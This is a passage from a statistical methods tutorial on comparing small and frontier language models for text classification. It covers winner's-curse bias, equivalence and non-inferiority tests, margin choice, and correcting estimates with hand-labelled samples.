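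Šuppa and Kopčan compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label, with published methods on 46 test sets. Jev's score was higher or at most half a point lower on 12. After Holm's correction, Jev was significantly better on 8, significantly worse on 30 and neither on the other 8. They had no error bars for most of the published scores, so they had to treat those as exact. Their intervals should still be about the right width when both methods were scored on the same items, because by Wang's rule the noise in the gap is then about the same as the noise in one score.

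The researcher should decide which comparisons to correct for together before seeing the results. If someone tries 20 prompts and reports only the one with $p = 0.03$, the correction should cover all 20 tests, because correcting for one test leaves the p-value unchanged.

### The winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of several models by test score creates another problem, because the winner is likely to be a model that had good luck. Suppose $K$ models are equally accurate and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. On average, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by $\sigma\kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With an error of 2 points, typical of about 225 items at 90% accuracy, the overstatement is:

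| Equal models | $\kappa_K$ | Overstatement of the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

If a study tests five small models and compares the best one with a single frontier model, a true 2-point lead for the frontier model will, on average, disappear from the results. Reporting the best of five prompts for one model has the same effect. Hilbig's comparison of the best model per task is less one-sided because it picks the best of five local models and the best of four commercial ones, which inflates both averages.

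The bias is smaller when the models are tested on the same items or differ in true accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of five equally accurate models scores about 1.6 points too high. If the models differ in accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement as $(1-h^2)\,\sigma_w\kappa_K$, where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the measured results and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences.

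*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which the paper estimates was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The safest remedy is to choose the model and prompt on one set of items and measure the gap on another. The score on the second set is then free of selection bias, although the chosen model may still not be the best one. Splitting an existing test set makes the measured gap less precise. If the researcher uses half of the 500 items for selection, the half-width of the gap's confidence interval on the other half rises from 2.8 to 3.9 points. Labelling extra items for selection avoids this loss.

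Xu and colleagues offer a correction for cases where no more labels are available. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of the items (268 of 500 on SWE-bench Verified), rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale down the average excess to account for the full set's larger size and subtract it from the top score. To test the method, they picked the leaders on half the items of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Some bias remains, so a separate test set is still better.

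### New items or new tasks

A test on 500 items from one task estimates which model is better on that task, but not which is better on political texts or customer messages in general, because the gap may differ on another task. To draw a conclusion about tasks in general, the researcher has to treat the tasks as a sample, as Hilbig did by redrawing the 34 tasks.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gap between tasks, $v$ the variance caused by the choice of items within one task, and $J$ the number of tasks. The standard error of the average gap is:

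$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{these tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{J}}, \qquad \operatorname{SE}_{\text{new tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + v}{J}}$$

Suppose there are 34 tasks, each with the paired standard error of 1.4 points from the main example, and $\tau$ is 5 points, roughly the spread implied by Hilbig's interval for Sonnet's lead over Gemma. The half-width is then 0.5 points for the average gap on these 34 tasks, but 1.7 points for tasks of this kind in general. Labelling 1,000 items per task instead of 500 leaves the general half-width at 1.7 points, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 1.2.

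Counting wins across tasks also gives a simple test, called the sign test. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Gemma 4 31B on 14 of Ibrahim and Zaki's 15 main tasks. If each model were equally likely to win a task, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times. The test ignores the size of each gap and assumes the tasks are independent, which they may not be if several use the same texts. Benchmark tasks also aren't a random sample of all possible tasks, so the sign test and even a good confidence interval apply only to tasks similar to those in the study.

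A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy in general, according to *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026). The report uses mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation together. Wang points out that if only one set of questions matters, there is no data noise, only prediction noise. That is rare in text classification, since a researcher who already had correct labels for every text would not need a model.

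A claim that small models can replace frontier models across a whole field requires the test over tasks, while a team with one archive to label needs the test over items, run on a sample from that archive. If the frontier model's lead averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 5 across tasks, the small model scores higher on about a third of tasks, and the team can't tell from the average whether its own task is one of them.

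## Showing that two models match

Showing that a small model matches a frontier model requires a test with an equivalence margin fixed in advance. A non-significant result from a test for a difference is not evidence that the two models match.

### A test on eight models

*Does Model Size Matter?* (Zadenoori, De Martino and colleagues, October 2025) compared five small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to the commercial models GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude-4. The models classified software requirements, for example by whether a requirement concerns security, from three collections of 510 to 625 requirements each. Every model got the same prompt, which contained solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

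The paper reports a mean F1 of 0.793 for the small models and 0.818 for the commercial ones, a difference that was not significant ($p = 0.296$). The means implied by its results table are 0.804 and 0.820, so the gap may be 1.6 points rather than 2.5. The next table uses those results and adds the best model of each kind.

| Collection | Small models, mean | Commercial models, mean | Llama 3 8B | Claude-4 |
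|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMISE | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| PROMISE Reclass | 0.734 | 0.753 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| SecReq | 0.860 | 0.873 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The significance test treats the models as the sample. It compares the gap between the two groups with the variation among models, so even 100,000 requirements per collection would hardly have made it more powerful. On a single collection, the three commercial models can have 56 possible sets of ranks among the eight models. The two most extreme sets are the top three places and the bottom three, so a rank test can't give a two-sided $p$ below 2/56, or about 0.036. A Bonferroni correction for three collections requires a $p$ below 0.017, so the difference on a collection would not be significant even if every commercial model beat every small one.

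An ordinary $t$-interval for the commercial models' lead, based on each model's average over the three collections, runs from −0.8 to 4.0 points. Eight models are therefore too few to rule out either no lead or a lead of nearly 4 points.

Zadenoori and colleagues warn that their test had low power and may have missed a real difference, since the commercial models had the higher mean on every collection. They also argue that a 2% loss would be acceptable in return for better privacy and lower resource use. But the interval includes losses of up to 4 points, so the study doesn't show the loss is only 2%.

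A company that wants to replace Claude-4 with Llama 3 8B needs a paired comparison of those two models, with the requirements as the sample. Using repeated runs as the sample makes a match too easy to show, because runs on the same items vary little. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bases an equivalence test on three runs and acknowledges that a paired test on its 5,000 items would have been stronger.

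### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin $m$, and the data have to rule this out. The usual method is called TOST, short for two one-sided tests. If $\hat d$ is the small model's observed score minus the frontier model's, the two test statistics are:

$$z_1 = \frac{\hat d + m}{\operatorname{SE}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{m - \hat d}{\operatorname{SE}}$$

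A large $z_1$ is evidence that the small model is not worse by $m$ or more, and a large $z_2$ is evidence that it is not better by $m$ or more. The models count as equivalent at the 5% level if both values exceed 1.645. The $p$-value for equivalence is the larger of the two one-sided $p$-values, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains. Checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$ gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its side.

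A non-inferiority test uses $z_1$ alone because it only has to show that the small model is not much worse. This is usually the right test for someone who wants to replace a frontier model with a cheaper one. Some researchers use a stricter 2.5% level, which corresponds to one end of the 95% interval.

In the previous section's 500-item example, the small model scores 2 points below the frontier model, with a paired standard error of 1.41 points. The 90% interval for the frontier model's lead is therefore −0.3 to 4.3 points.

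| Margin | $p$ for "not much worse" | $p$ for "not much better" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.50 | 0.002 | none |
| 3 points | 0.24 | 0.0002 | none |
| 5 points | 0.017 | below 0.0001 | non-inferior, and also equivalent |

With a 3-point margin, the study shows neither a difference nor a match. It does show that the small model is less than 5 points worse, even at the stricter 2.5% significance level.

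Two scores can also be both significantly different and equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, compared each model's results in English and Korean on 900 pairs of puzzles. The difference was significant for four of the 12 models under McNemar's test, but none of these four differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

### How many items a match needs

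The number of items needed to show a match depends on the margin, on how often the models disagree, and on the true gap. If the models are equally accurate, an equivalence test has 80% power with:

$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \operatorname{Var}(D)}{m^2}$$

A non-inferiority test uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, because only one test has to succeed. As in the example, the table assumes that exactly one model is right on 10% of items.

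| Margin | Equivalence, models equally good | Non-inferiority, models equally good | Non-inferiority, frontier model 2 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,140 | 1,550 | impossible |
| 3 points | 950 | 690 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 340 | 250 | 680 |

If the frontier model is 2 points better and the margin is 3 points, the true gap is only 1 point below the margin, so the test needs about nine times as many items as it would if the models were equal.

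*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives similar item counts for comparing compressed models, such as quantized ones, with their originals. Its equivalence formula uses a z-value of 0.84 for power, which gives only about 60% power when the models are equal. Reaching 80% power requires about 1.39 times as many items as the paper lists.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a margin stated in advance, and ten had no number, only terms such as "negligible". In a separate analysis of 309 comparisons between Llama 3.1 models and their compressed versions, 17% met the criterion for equivalence within 2 points and 6% showed a significant difference. About 78% showed neither, so the test sets were mostly too small to establish either result.

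### Choosing the margin

Where possible, the margin should depend on the cost of errors. If the small model saves an amount $s$ per text and each extra wrong label costs $c$, the small model is worth using as long as its accuracy is behind by less than:

$$m = \frac{s}{c}$$

At the prices Ibrahim and Zaki paid, labelling 1,000 texts with Gemma 4 31B costs about $7.85 less than with Claude Fable 5.1. If each extra error costs 50 cents, that saving covers an accuracy gap of up to 1.6 points, so the margin for a match is 1.6 points. If each error costs 10 cents, the margin is 7.9 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs only 81 cents more than Gemma per 1,000 texts, so at 50 cents per error the margin against it is 0.16 points. Confirming a match that close would take over 200,000 hand-labelled items. A wider margin would require fewer, but Gemma would need another advantage, such as privacy, to justify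 it.

Misses and false alarms often have different costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive texts, and let $\Delta_{\text{miss}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{false}}$ be the small model's extra miss rate and extra false-positive rate. Then:

$$\text{extra cost per text} = \pi\, c_{\text{miss}}\,\Delta_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\, c_{\text{false}}\,\Delta_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, a miss costs $20 and a false alarm costs 10 cents. Missing an extra 5% of harmful messages costs an average of 1 cent per message classified, while flagging an extra 5% of harmless ones costs about half a cent. Yet the extra misses lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, while the extra false alarms lower it by almost 5. A team with these costs should set separate margins for recall and the false-positive rate, because a margin on accuracy would hardly limit the more expensive error.

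Some studies choose a margin that is small compared with other gaps between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because its two groups of models are 30 to 48 points apart, and repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7. Tests with such a margin can show that a gap is relatively small, but not that it is small enough for a user's needs.

Studies can also report the smallest margin at which the two models count as matching, which is 4.3 points in the 500-item example, so that readers can decide whether a difference that large matters for their use. Researchers who see the 4.3 and then choose a margin of 5, however, are fitting the margin to the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin instead of fixing one in advance. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does both. Its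 main system matched GPT-5.2 within the 5-point margin set in advance, but matched Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the paper calls the second result near-parity.

### Equivalence tests in AgentFloor

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) tested whether small open-weight models can match GPT-5 at using software tools. It is a rare comparison of small and frontier models with a margin set in advance, 10 points, though its tasks are not text classification. The table compares the share of runs that Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 completed correctly at six levels of difficulty.

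| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference and 95% interval, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without tools | 100.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 (8.9 to 33.3) | Gemma better |
| One tool call | 100.0% | 97.8% | 2.2 (0.0 to 6.7) | equivalent |
| Two calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to 6.7) | undecided |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | 2.2 (−13.3 to 17.8) | undecided |
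| Combining several sources | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to 15.6) | undecided |
| Long plans with constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) | GPT-5 better |
| All levels | 60.0% | 59.6% | 0.4 (−5.1 to 5.8) | equivalent |

Karmakar and Chatterjee don't claim a match on the three undecided levels, although two of the gaps there are only 2.2 points. The overall match comes partly from averaging Gemma's large lead on the easiest level with GPT-5's lead on the hardest.

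The intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new tasks. The 270 pairs of runs in the overall comparison come from only 30 tasks, each with three wordings run three times. On the easiest level, all nine of GPT-5's failures were on one of the five tasks. If each task counts as one observation, Gemma 4 26B's 20-point lead on that level has a standard error of 20 points. Gemma also had the highest overall score of 16 open-weight models, so part of its score may be luck.

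A 10-point margin would be too wide for many classification projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash led Gemma 4 31B by an average of 7.5 points in Ibrahim and Zaki's study, yet the two models would pass a large enough equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

### Different errors behind equal scores

Even a convincing match on accuracy or F1 doesn't show that two models give the same labels. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, which had 198 items, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong.

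Models with nearly the same F1 can differ in how many relevant items they miss and how many false alarms they raise. On PROMISE Reclass, Qwen2-7B had an F1 of 0.70 and Grok-4 had 0.69. Qwen had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.96, while Grok had 0.60 and 0.82. With 100 relevant requirements, Qwen would miss 4 and raise about 79 false alarms, while Grok would miss 18 and raise about 55. Qwen would suit a team that reviews every flagged requirement and wants to miss as few as possible.

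The errors can also affect different kinds of text. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Terra with small fine-tuned encoders on detecting sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. The models' macro F1 scores were fairly close, but GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged comments such as religious advice on modesty, while the encoders missed implicit sexism. A moderation team that switched from one to the other would therefore remove different comments.

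Relying on labelling errors to cancel out is risky, even for researchers who only need the share of texts with a certain label. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hate speech. Mistral labelled 75.2% of the tweets as hate speech and Qwen2.5 labelled 70.6%. Zephyr's share was exactly 43.0%, because the 68 hateful tweets it missed were offset by 68 harmless ones it flagged.

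Zephyr's errors would shrink the difference between two groups even if its error rates were the same in both. It flags 68.4% of hateful tweets and 23.9% of harmless ones. If 20% of one group's tweets and 60% of the other's were hateful, it would flag about 33% and 51%, reducing the difference from 40 to 18 percentage points.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong research conclusions. In September 2025, they had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that UK Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

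For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = \alpha + \beta x$$

Here $y$ is the label and $x$ shows which group a text belongs to. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if only one of the two regressions showed a significant difference between the groups, or if both did but in opposite directions. The overall rate in the table gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

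| Model | Wrong overall | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

Qwen2.5 32B, a small model, nearly matches GPT-4o, which was the best model in the study but already old at the time. However, different models and prompts often fail on different hypotheses. For 69.7% of the hypotheses where there was no significant difference, at least one combination of a prompt and one of the seven best models gave a false positive. A researcher who tried several combinations could often find one that gave the desired result. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion that results from such choices "LLM hacking", whether it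 is deliberate or accidental.

A high F1 gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task about essays, some combinations had a weighted F1 of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. F1 doesn't measure whether a model makes more mistakes in one group than in the other, and uneven errors can create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one.

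These rates partly reflect how Baumann and colleagues define a wrong conclusion. If $p$ moves from 0.049 with human labels to 0.051 with a model's labels, the conclusion counts as wrong, although a second team of human coders could easily cause the same change. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, for hypotheses that fell just short of significance with human labels, but errors remained common far from the threshold.

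### Correcting results with hand-labelled texts

A small hand-labelled sample can correct an estimate based on a model's labels. If researchers know the model's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), they can recover the true share $p$ from the reported share $\hat p$, as *AuAu* (2026) does:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Correcting the counts with error rates from the hand-labelled sample would turn Zephyr's 33% and 51% back into 20% and 60%. The correction works only if those error rates also apply to the texts being counted. If a model flags one group's harmless tweets more often than another's, the correction needs separate error rates for each group.

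Prediction-powered inference avoids the need for known error rates. The researcher labels a random sample of $n$ texts by hand, measures how far the model's average is off on that sample, and adds the difference to the model's average for all $N$ texts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

Suppose a model flags 30% of 10,000 comments. In a random sample of 500, human coders flag 120 (24%) and the model flags 145 (29%). Subtracting the 5-point difference from the model's 30% gives a corrected estimate of 25%. If the model and the coders disagree on 55 of the 500 comments, the 95% interval is 25% ± 3.0 points. The hand labels alone would give 24% ± 3.7 points, so using the model's labels narrows the interval about as much as hand-labelling another 270 comments would.

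*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction removes the model's bias because the model's average on a random sample has the same expected value as its average on the whole collection. The remaining uncertainty is about the differences between human and model labels.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to samples in which some texts are more likely to be chosen than others. It first predicts each human label from the model's label and other information, which gives $\hat g_i$, and then corrects the prediction for texts with a human label:

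$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if a human labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing that text. A text with a 5% chance of selection gets a weight of 20 because it represents 20 similar texts. So researchers can check more of the difficult texts without biasing the result, as long as they know the selection probabilities.

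*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on four collections. On average, both gave more accurate regression results than the hand labels alone. DSL did better overall, but on a misinformation collection it did worse than the hand labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels.

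Baumann and colleagues are less positive about corrections. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positives for 30 to 38% of hypotheses where there was no real difference. DSL reduced this rate, and a related method brought it down to about the intended 5%, but the corrected analyses missed many more real differences. With 1,000 hand labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20% on average. Their collections had at most about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 hand labels often covered so much of the data that the model labels added little information. Corrections should be more useful for a collection of a million texts.

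All these methods assume that the hand labels are correct. For texts with no single right answer, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range of results instead. It uses disagreement between language models to find the ambiguous texts, which human coders can then review.

After a correction, the main drawback of a less accurate model is that it needs more hand labels. In the 500-item example, the small model mislabels 12% of texts and the frontier model 10%. If the collection is large and each model's errors are balanced between the two labels, the small model needs about 20% more hand labels for the same precision, or 600 instead of 500. A researcher can compare the cost of the extra 100 labels with the savings from using the small model.
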